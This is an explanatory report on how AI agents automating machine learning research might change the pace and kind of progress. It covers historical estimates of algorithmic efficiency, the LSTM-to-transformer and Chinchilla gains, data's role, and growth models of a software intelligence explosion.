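# How machine learning progress would change if AI systems did most of the research

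## What machine learning research consists of and what it means to automate it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs by fitting them to data rather than writing out their rules by hand. The result is a model, a very large set of numbers called parameters that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs are good. Researchers look for ways to improve this process, such as network designs that learn more from the same text, cleaner data, or code that uses chips more efficiently.

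Advances in machine learning take research labour, meaning the thinking and programming that go into research. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. AI companies now give part of it to agents, which are programs built on language models that write code, run it and act on the results over many steps. An automated researcher is an agent that does research tasks with little or no human help. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

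### The life of one improvement

Nearly all language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. To make a prediction it looks back over the earlier tokens through many parallel units, the attention heads, and each head stores two short lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. While the model is in use, this store takes up memory on the chip. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), in which a company that publishes open models documents how it trained its three-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, gives the sum for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3 8B reading 8,192 tokens:

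2 (key and value) × 2 bytes × 8,192 tokens × 32 layers × 32 heads × 128 numbers per head ≈ 4 gigabytes

Suppose a researcher thinks of having every four heads share one set of keys and values. The 32 heads in the formula become 8, the store shrinks to 1 gigabyte, and the same chip can handle longer texts or more users. Researchers published this improvement in 2023 as grouped query attention, and developers have since adopted it widely.

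The formula doesn't show whether the model gets worse, and thinking harder seldom helps. For instance, small models trained on a large archive of scientific papers can come out weaker, even though the papers look like ideal training text. So the researcher runs an ablation, which compares small training runs that differ in only one respect.

Somebody has to write the code for a proposed change. If the change is to attention, that can include writing kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on the chip. If a kernel is slow, a design that saves memory in theory may run slower in practice. Somebody also has to set the hyperparameters, the values that people fix before training starts, such as the number of layers or the learning rate (the size of each adjustment). Sharing keys and values leaves the model with fewer parameters, so a fair comparison may require making other parts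 of the model larger.

The standard test for SmolLM3 was to train a model with one billion parameters on 45 billion tokens of text, which took about a day and a half on eight Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 300 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), roughly a thousandth of what the final model needed. The team looked at the loss, a measure of prediction error, and also at scores on sets of test questions, because loss alone can mislead. For example, a model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages simply because Wikipedia is easier to predict.

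Results from small models do not always hold for large ones. In Hugging Face's experience, a team can safely drop a change that hurts a small model, but a change that helps a small model sometimes does nothing for a large one. Teams therefore test changes at increasing scale, with more tokens and with models closer to the final size. The SmolLM3 team trained test models at full size on 100 billion tokens, compared with 11 trillion in the final run. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, could not run every test at full size and ran some on a model with three billion parameters instead.

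Hugging Face then adopts a change if tests show that it improves performance on the abilities the team cares about, or that it brings some other benefit, such as lower memory use, without reducing performance too much. Grouped query attention qualifies because it uses less memory. The altered design becomes the new baseline, and the team tests the next candidate against it.

Last, the improvement goes into a large training run, which begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Later stages, including reinforcement learning, turn that predictor into a useful system. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. The SmolLM3 team had to restart its main run after a trillion tokens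 because of a scaling problem that its small tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much the same sequence inside a leading company, adds steps for writing evaluations and searching for unsafe behaviour, and warns that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

The final training run of SmolLM3 used 276,480 GPU-hours of computing power, or compute. This was its training compute. More than 100 ablations used another 115,200 GPU-hours of experiment compute, and the restart and debugging used 46,080 more, so over a third of the total went to something other than the final run. These figures don't include inference compute, which trained models use when they run, whether for customers or for researchers. Automated researchers could use a lot of it, because an agent that writes the code for an ablation also runs on chips. Automation therefore replaces research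 labour with inference compute, and all three uses can compete for the same machines.

### Six phases of research work

A research organisation does much more than the work that goes into a single improvement. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, lists more than sixty tasks in six phases. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks.

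How many hours and chips each phase takes is less certain. Little data exists on what AI research work consists of, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. Interviews give a rough idea. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) spoke to eight researchers, who described planning and forming hypotheses as vital but quick, and coding and debugging as similarly vital but slow, even for senior people.

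| Phase | Typical work | Research labour | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Choosing directions, stopping projects, dividing up chips | Few hours, much judgement | Almost none, though it directs all the rest |
| Designing | Research ideas, experiment plans, engineering specifications | Few hours, much judgement | Little |
| Building | Code, kernels, datasets | The largest share of hours | Little for code; inference compute where models generate or filter data |
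| Running | Training and evaluation runs, care of hardware, serving models | Long watches and sudden repairs | Nearly all training and experiment compute |
| Analysing | Interpreting experiments, examining models, reading outside work | Skilled reading and reasoning | Modest, mainly for extra evaluations |
| Communicating | Findings, feedback, status reports | Grows with the size of the organisation | Almost none |

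Labour and compute are therefore concentrated in different stages of research. If agents speed up only the building stage, more experiments will wait for the same chips unless somebody gets better at choosing which ones to run. That skill, called research taste, is used mostly in the deciding and designing stages.

### Degrees of automation

Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, the AI does large chunks of the task under a person's close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

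Three broad categories are enough to describe research as a whole. When AI is an assistant, people do the research and delegate parts of it, so most tasks are at 3 or below. AI supplies most of the labour when most of the work, measured in the hours people would have needed to do it, is at 4 or 5, though people may still choose the directions and approve the large runs. Under full automation, AI systems carry out every phase, including choosing what to study. Leading companies have moved beyond the bottom of this range. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

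A forecaster who predicts that AI will do "most of the labour" has to specify which tasks count, because the list of tasks can change as research is automated. If agents take over nine tenths of today's tasks and people move on to new tasks that agents cannot do, AI does most of the research by the old list but a good deal less of it by the new one.

Full automation may also be hard to anticipate. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder from software engineering, through running experiments and producing ideas, to strategy and leadership. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks (standard tests) for the upper two rungs, and they expect that data on those rungs may appear only shortly before full automation.

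### Why a share of code is not a share of research

The amount of code that AI writes is easy to measure, but OpenAI says such indicators are hard to interpret because their relationship to research progress is uncertain.

Writing code belongs mainly to the building phase. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI does all of it instantly, the other half still takes as long as before, so the researcher's output at most doubles (1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2). If AI makes programming ten times as fast, output rises by a factor of about 1.8 (1 / (0.5 + 0.05)). Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. AI could therefore write close to 100% of the code while uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise a researcher's output, stays quite modest. Progress may speed up by less than that where experiments have to wait for chips.

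The calculation can also be wrong in the other direction, because it holds the mix of work fixed. When code is easier to produce, people may build tools and run tests that they would once have skipped.

Code is also unusually easy to check, because it either passes its tests or fails them. AI as Normal Technology's August 2026 essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* criticizes most evaluations of agents' research ability for covering only narrow tasks that are easy to check in this way. Research results can be much harder to judge. One of Owen's interviewees imagined an agent that implements a method from a paper and reports that it failed. The method may be bad, or the agent may have made a mistake, and someone has to find out which before dropping the idea.

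### How fast, and what kind of progress

How fast AI would improve under automated research is a separate question from what the improvements would consist of. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an early 2026 essay on AI policy, illustrates the difference with cars: going from 200 to 300 miles an hour is a great gain in speed, but a car that can fly is a different sort of machine.

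On pace, experts disagree widely. The CSET workshop drew participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, and those with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced systems or slower progress with an early plateau. Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement to different pictures of how automation unfolds:

- Explosion: AI at first raises productivity by perhaps 20%, the better systems that result automate more of the work, and the multiplier climbs to 10, then 100, then 1,000.
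- Fizzle: automation spreads just as widely, but research yields too little to drive further compounding, and capabilities level off.
- Amdahl's law: some activities, such as conceiving whole research programmes, resist automation and set the pace for everything else.
- Expanding pie: progress may be very rapid, yet it keeps calling for new kinds of contribution that only people can make.

Workshop participants broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and worth preparing for. They were less hopeful that evidence would settle the matter in advance. For example, models in 2025 had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard, which one side could take as a sign of limited general intelligence and the other as a fault in the software around the model.

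The question of kind has had less attention, and it has at least four possible answers.

Research might shift towards many small techniques, each designed for one model, chip, dataset or task. Hugging Face tells its readers that they have neither the time nor the compute to test every component they could change. AI systems that did research would ease the shortage of time, but not of compute. An agent could write a kernel for a single chip or tune the hyperparameters of a single model, even when the gain would be too small to justify a week of a specialist's work. Most of these gains would be lost when the model or chip went out of use.

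Automated research might instead produce a few general methods that, like the transformer, work across many tasks and keep improving results as compute grows. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks this could happen soon. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he wrote in November 2026 that simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years, and that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027". He cites a precedent in mathematics, where an upgraded OpenAI model began to answer long-standing questions one after another. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a computer can check a formal proof without training anything, while an idea about pretraining has to be tested in increasingly large training runs.

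A new paradigm would replace the current recipe, in which developers train a model in one long run and then release it. One example might be a system that keeps learning from its own experience, as people do. Toner and colleagues count the lack of this ability among the weaknesses of present systems. Forecasters can say the least about this outcome. Epoch AI concedes that future systems might make progress in ways unlike human research, in which case a list of today's tasks would not capture that progress.

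Automation could also speed up research without changing its mix of large and small ideas. Hyperdimensional describes this as the bearish case and adds that most of the public might not notice even a dramatic acceleration, because they have already lost track of the current pace.

Automated research can include both bespoke and general work, and the mix affects the pace of progress. A bespoke kernel saves compute on one chip, while a general method raises software efficiency (how much a fixed amount of compute achieves) for every later model that uses it. A year of bespoke work could therefore produce the same speed-up as a year with one general discovery, but leave researchers in a much weaker position for the following year.

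## What past progress was made of

To tell whether automation has changed the mix of bespoke and general work, a forecaster has to know what the mix was when people did the research. The best evidence comes from studies of software progress, which is any improvement in AI systems that does not come from more compute. It includes better network designs, training methods, data and code.

### Measuring software progress

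The usual method is to fix a level of performance and track how much training compute developers need to reach it. Suppose the best method of 2020 needs 8,000 GPU-hours to reach a certain loss, and a method from 2023 reaches the same loss in 1,000. Software efficiency has risen eightfold. Since 8 = 2 × 2 × 2, the compute requirement has halved three times in 36 months, or once every 12 months. The general formula is:

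halving time = time elapsed ÷ log₂(old compute ÷ new compute)

A developer who spends all 8,000 GPU-hours on the 2023 method should get a model as good as the old method would have produced with 64,000. Researchers call the 64,000 GPU-hours effective compute. This assumes the saving is still eightfold at the larger budget, which is often untrue.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied the method to image recognition. Their fixed target was the accuracy that AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, achieved on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, developers could match that accuracy with 44 times less compute, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have produced an 11-fold improvement in hardware over the same period.

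The estimated share of progress that came from software depends heavily on the accuracy target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved in less than one month. Early networks might need almost unlimited compute to reach modern accuracy, so a hard target makes nearly all of the improvement look like it came from software.

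### Estimates from the historical record

Instead of relying on a single target, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted an equation to data on 124 image models, in which accuracy rises with training compute, number of training images and year of publication. They measured software progress as the effect of the year, with compute and data held constant. By their estimate, software progress halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Between pairs of well-known models, they attributed 25–70% of the improvement to better algorithms and most of the rest to compute.

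Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using results on three standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, and let every parameter and every token count for more as the years passed:

loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

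Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The fitted values of a and b give the speed of software progress. The compute requirement halved every 8.4 months (confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of a little under 3× a year. Extrapolating that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000×. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, and Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to it.

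They also listed reasons for caution. No two models in their data showed a gain close to 22,000×. The formula assumes that models of every size get the same yearly benefit, although older designs can beat transformers when both are small. Versions that relaxed this assumption fitted the data about as well. The method also could not separate better data from better use of the same data. Researchers have since studied the last two problems, and their results change the account of what progress consisted of.

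### Two changes behind most of the gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran ablations on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They put back one older component at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made little difference. A newer activation function (a simple operation inside each layer) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of marking word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Changes to the learning-rate schedule saved less than 5%. The largest reductions, about 1.87× each, came from a better optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters) and from moving the step that keeps the network's numbers in a steady range.

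The efficiency gains also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes at once, efficiency fell by 1.33×, not the 3.43× expected from reversing each change separately. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T. Testing changes one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed. Even with generous figures from other papers for better data and text processing, the total gain stayed below 100×, far short of 22,000×.

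A second set of experiments explained much of the gap. Before the transformer, the leading design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one token at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and 1.9 is the estimated error that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The saving therefore grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. A transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, so years of refinement hardly changed the exponent.

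The other large change corrected a rule for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more training data. OpenAI researchers published the rule in 2020, and it favoured larger models too strongly, which wasted more compute as training runs grew. DeepMind researchers published a better balance in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues used the published scaling laws to calculate the gain from this correction, without training new models.

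They estimate the following shares of the gains at 2023 compute budgets (about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP). Because the gains multiply, each share is a fraction of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total | Effect of more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% | Gain grows |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | 16% | Gain grows at large scale |
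| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% | Gain assumed constant |
| Total, 2012–2023 | about 3,360× | 100% | |

The total is about 2.1× a year, which leaves a 6.5-fold gap between this estimate and that of Ho and colleagues. Better data or many small techniques could explain the gap, but so could an error in the extrapolation.

That error could be large. The final experiments took three days on eight older chips, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at a compute level they had measured, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. They also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. The conclusion that two changes dominate is more reliable than the total, because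 it held in all of these variations.

The estimate of the scale-dependent share may be too low. The largest gain in the third row comes from mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, and Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a constant 2×. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two other studies that estimate gains of 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. The gain keeps rising with compute in both studies, although they disagree about its size.

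### How one invention can look like steady progress

The transformer is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its percentage benefit grows with the compute used in training. As training compute grows, such an improvement can produce a smooth upward trend long after researchers have stopped inventing new methods.

Suppose a field adopts a new method whose advantage over the old one starts at tenfold and doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. After that, nobody changes the method, but training budgets grow tenfold every two years.

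| Years since adoption | Training compute | Efficiency relative to the old method | Efficiency relative to the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10× | 1× |
| 2 | 10 | 20× | 1× |
| 4 | 100 | 40× | 1× |
| 6 | 1,000 | 80× | 1× |
| 8 | 10,000 | 160× | 1× |

Measured growth in software efficiency depends on the baseline. An analyst who compares each year's model with the old method will correctly calculate growth of 41% a year for eight years, while one who uses the new method as the baseline will correctly calculate no growth.

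Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect with realistic figures. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. Real budgets have grown faster than those in the example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports growth of about 5× a year for the training runs that use the most compute.

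Developers with growing budgets still get this gain, but they would not have got it without the growth. Forethought estimated the difference from figures in the first version of Gundlach's study. Between 2017 and 2025, software efficiency rose about 21,400× as compute actually grew, doubling every seven months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen 155×, doubling every 13 months, with nearly all of the gain coming from replacing the LSTM. For small developers working at 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the whole improvement at perhaps 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give over ten years.

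### Better data and a faster estimate

None of this work measures the contribution of data very well, because loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different texts.

In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who co-wrote the language-model study, argues that most software progress may have come from improvements in data. He also thinks the older figure of 3× a year was too low. His best guess, including training after pretraining, is about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. Two later studies that compared models on broad sets of tests had given central estimates of 6× and 16×.

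A rate of 10× a year would imply a millionfold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two models whose designs are not very different. Ho takes this as a reason to look beyond algorithms. Scale-dependence may explain part of the gain, but he gives data the larger role, drawing on Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter them heavily, buy material from experts and have models write new examples. Leading companies spend billions of dollars on this work. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, can also save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance for about 3% of the training compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so it exaggerates the savings for a company starting from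 nothing.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of datasets and model recipes separately. They chose one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the recipes on different datasets, and scored the results on ten fairly easy sets of test questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the change in model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, well below the 44 obtained by multiplying the two separate savings.

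This is good evidence that data contributed more than design at small scale, but the result may not hold for the largest models. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor data, so it benefits from careful selection. Patel and Han suspect that a large model can make use of almost any text, and that strict filtering can harm it by leaving too little. They also point out that many advances in model design made larger runs possible by preventing training from breaking down, a benefit that measurements of compute saved at small scale do not include.

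Estimates of software progress therefore range from modest to very fast, partly because they measure different things. The estimate of 2.1× a year is for predicting text, while Ho's 10× covers a much wider set of abilities, including those from reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates that range from about 9% a year, for improvements that do not depend on scale, to 3.2× a year, for the falling cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance. Ho calls his figure a guess and the underlying data thin. He also cites a statistical correction for differences in software quality between companies, which could reduce the older growth rates by a factor of up to nine.

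### Whether the pattern should continue

Two changes accounted for most of the measured gain in pretraining up to 2023. This may be because machine learning has a few large improvements to find and little else. Or there may have been many small improvements but too few people to pursue them, in which case progress by automated researchers could follow a very different pattern.

Gundlach's combined tests support the first explanation. If small improvements usually overlap as much as those four did, finding hundreds more might add less than their separate results suggest. Byrnes (2026) similarly estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have given less than 10× since 2018. He reads this as weak evidence that researchers quickly approach the limit of what their data and hardware allow.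 Gains from writing code for particular chips are also limited, because code can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

But the measurements are badly suited to finding small techniques. Gundlach and colleagues could test only published methods, and companies keep many of theirs secret. Counting arithmetic operations also misses work that makes the same operations run faster. FlashAttention, a kernel that reduces the traffic between a chip and its memory, made some training runs three times as fast without lowering the count.

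Some bespoke work does not show up even in a company's own yearly figures. In an example from Byrnes, a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then spend months getting back to 60%. Their work makes training 1.5 times as fast, but a comparison with the previous year shows the same utilization and more compute, so the whole improvement appears to come from hardware. Past research may have included a great deal of bespoke work that could not show up in the long-run estimates.

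People inside the companies describe progress as coming from more improvements. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that leading developers regularly find many small improvements of about 1.2×, some of about 2× and, occasionally, one of about 10×. He guessed that the total was around 4× a year. About eight independent gains of 1.2× would produce that total, but it would be much lower if the gains overlapped as Gundlach's did. Byrnes suspects that such totals count some improvements twice, once as software and again as hardware. He also says that he has no experience training language models, while Amodei has a great deal.

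Data is the clearest example of progress through patient, cumulative work. The 12.0× gain in Patel and Han's experiment came from successive rounds of collecting, extracting and filtering web text, with no single invention comparable to the transformer. The better datasets helped both old and new model recipes, so many developers could use each improvement. A long series of modest but widely applicable steps like this fits neither category in the choice between a few general methods and many narrow ones.

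More labour could also plausibly speed up this work. Patel and Han report a comment by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in data look like ones an automated researcher could find by training models on different selections and comparing the results. The main obstacle is that most of the datasets are selections from the same web archive, and selection can improve a fixed stock of text only so far. Patel and Han did not test whether text written by models can extend that stock.

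Large scale-dependent improvements pose a different problem for a forecast. Gundlach and colleagues note that such a method may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test, so researchers without large training runs could miss it. More compute makes these methods easier to find. Forethought gives the example of a world that had never found the transformer. By 2026, even a poor implementation might beat an LSTM by 100×, compared with 1,000× for a good one, and somebody would surely notice an improvement that large.

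The simplest expectation is that progress would slow if compute stopped growing, because part of the past rate came from larger budgets. But Forethought argues that each new level of compute may make different methods worthwhile, and that researchers have had little time to explore those that help only at today's scale. If so, the rate at which people found improvements for smaller models is a weak guide to how many remain for larger ones. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat the historical 3× a year as the rate that research labour alone would have produced.

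## How research effort turns into progress, and when returns diminish

Forecasting the effect of automated researchers requires a model of how much progress a given amount of research effort produces, and how that changes once people have used up the easier ideas. Economists developed such a model for whole economies in the 1990s, and most forecasts of automated AI research use some version of it.

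### The law of motion

The model sums up the state of software in a single number, A, which here stands for software efficiency. It rises at the speed

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

where R is research effort, for example the number of researchers at work, and δ is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ accounts for the inefficiency of working in parallel, since researchers sometimes duplicate each other's discoveries or have to wait for each other's results. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.41 times as fast (2^0.5), and making it ten times as fast takes a hundred times as many researchers.

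The exponent β shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is clearer in the growth rate, which comes from dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

With β at 0, a team of constant size could improve software by the same percentage every year forever. With β at 0.5, every doubling of A cuts this growth rate by 29%, and with β at 1 it cuts the rate in half. Growth slows because some gains are available only once, even though the researchers are as good as before. For example, Tadepalli points out that developers have already removed duplicated text from their web data and corrected the balance between model size and training data.

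To keep the growth rate steady, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. During steady growth, therefore,

r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R

The ratio r, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, a field that doubles all the research it has ever done makes its software four times as efficient. The formula is popular partly because it needs only two growth rates, not separate measurements of λ and β.

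### Harder ideas in a fast-moving field

The economist Charles Jones proposed this model in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Earlier theories implied that more researchers should make an economy grow faster, but economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers rose exponentially. A positive β explains this because it means that problems were getting harder, and the growing workforce was only keeping up.

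*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in individual industries, including computer chips, agriculture and drug development. The density of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Even so, those figures imply a high r. Over forty years at that pace, density doubled about 20 times, while effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, so r was roughly 5. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, cites similar estimates of r from Davidson's earlier work, about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though both may be somewhat too high.

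Ideas can therefore get much harder to find while r stays far above 1. Chip progress still did not become self-accelerating, because a faster chip helps an engineer design the next one but does not add another engineer. If AI is doing the research, more efficient AI software does add researchers.

### When software supplies its own researchers

Suppose AI systems do all the research labour on a fixed number of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R in the growth equation gives

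growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β) = A^(β(r−1))

If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates with no new hardware, which is called a software intelligence explosion. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady rate, and if r is below 1, growth slows.

Forethought illustrates the two outcomes with a laboratory that starts with one automated researcher, who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the laboratory can run a second researcher. In one version, each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and in the other, one and a half times as many.

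| Doubling | Researchers at work | Papers needed, if each doubling takes 3× as many | Months | Papers needed, if each doubling takes 1.5× as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. The outcome depends on whether the number of papers grows faster or slower than the number of researchers, which doubles each time.

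Near the threshold, the growth rate changes slowly. If β = 0.5 and r = 1.2, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.1, so it doubles only after A has doubled ten times, which makes software about a thousand times as efficient. With the same β and r = 0.8, the growth rate halves over those ten doublings. After three doublings, it has risen by 23% in the first case and fallen by 19% in the second, a difference that would be hard to see in data as noisy as the existing estimates of software progress.

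The value of r alone does not determine how quickly progress accelerates either. If λ is 1 and r is 1.2, β is 0.83, and the growth rate doubles after six doublings of A instead of ten. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use averages from three areas of AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of A makes growth 1.31 times as fast, and growth is ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but raises the number of doublings needed to 17. However, Tadepalli's model excludes a λ above 1, which means that researchers working in parallel make one another more productive, the opposite of duplication.

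If r stayed above 1 forever, A would become infinite in a finite time. In the accelerating version of Forethought's laboratory, this happens after eight months. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that friction in finite systems usually bends this kind of curve, called hyperbolic growth, into an S-shape long before that point. Fixed hardware can do only so much, so r must eventually fall to zero. Forethought sees no good reason to think that limit lies just above the level of the first fully automated researchers, because human intelligence was merely the first on Earth good enough for science. Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked the law of motion only against growth of a few per cent a year, so applying it to an explosion means extrapolating far beyond that range.

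Automation would also raise R once, at the start, whatever the value of r. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to produce about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the token count is wrong by a factor of ten. But the first systems to match experts might need far more computing power than today's. Forethought considers a case in which an AI system has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so 10 million copies do the work of a few thousand people. Duplicated work would reduce the benefit further. With λ at 0.5, a thousandfold increase in researchers makes progress about 32 times as fast, even if they never have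 to wait for chips to run their experiments.

Because this first jump is so large, progress could be fast even with r below 1. In another of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before full automation by comparing past software progress with growth in human research effort. Forethought reports Epoch AI's 2024 estimates. Tadepalli uses the 2025 estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, as do Chan and colleagues. The intervals in brackets are 90%, except the one for chess, which is 95%.

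| Field | 2024 estimate of r | 2025 estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) |
| Language models | none | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | (0.38 to 2.71) |
| Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | none |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | none |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | none |

Forethought starts from the figure for image recognition and makes three adjustments. Most estimates cover only training efficiency, so Forethought multiplies r by up to two to include better fine-tuning, better tools around the model, and ways of making it run faster. It multiplies r by perhaps another two for new abilities, which efficiency figures do not fully capture. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. Forethought then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2, because hardware would stop growing in a software intelligence explosion, whereas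 past researchers always had more of it to experiment with. These adjustments are judgements based on little data, and the final range extends well to either side of 1.

The data are also imperfect, since most of the estimates measure research effort by counting the papers or authors in a field. Transformers depend on residual connections, which carry a layer's input directly past that layer, but these came from computer vision, so a count of language research leaves them out. Adding every vision paper would include them, along with a great deal of work that has no bearing on language. Counting staff at AI companies avoids having to choose papers but leaves out the universities whose ideas the companies use. The true r is higher than the estimate if the number of missing researchers grew more slowly than the number counted, and lower if it grew faster.

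The measure of output is no better. Language models have only an average rate of progress, so the estimate has to assume that software improved at a constant pace. The measure also describes the efficiency of training, while the number of automated researchers depends on the efficiency of running a trained model. Part of the measured progress needed growing compute, so, as Chan and colleagues point out, the estimate of r is too high for a world with fixed hardware.

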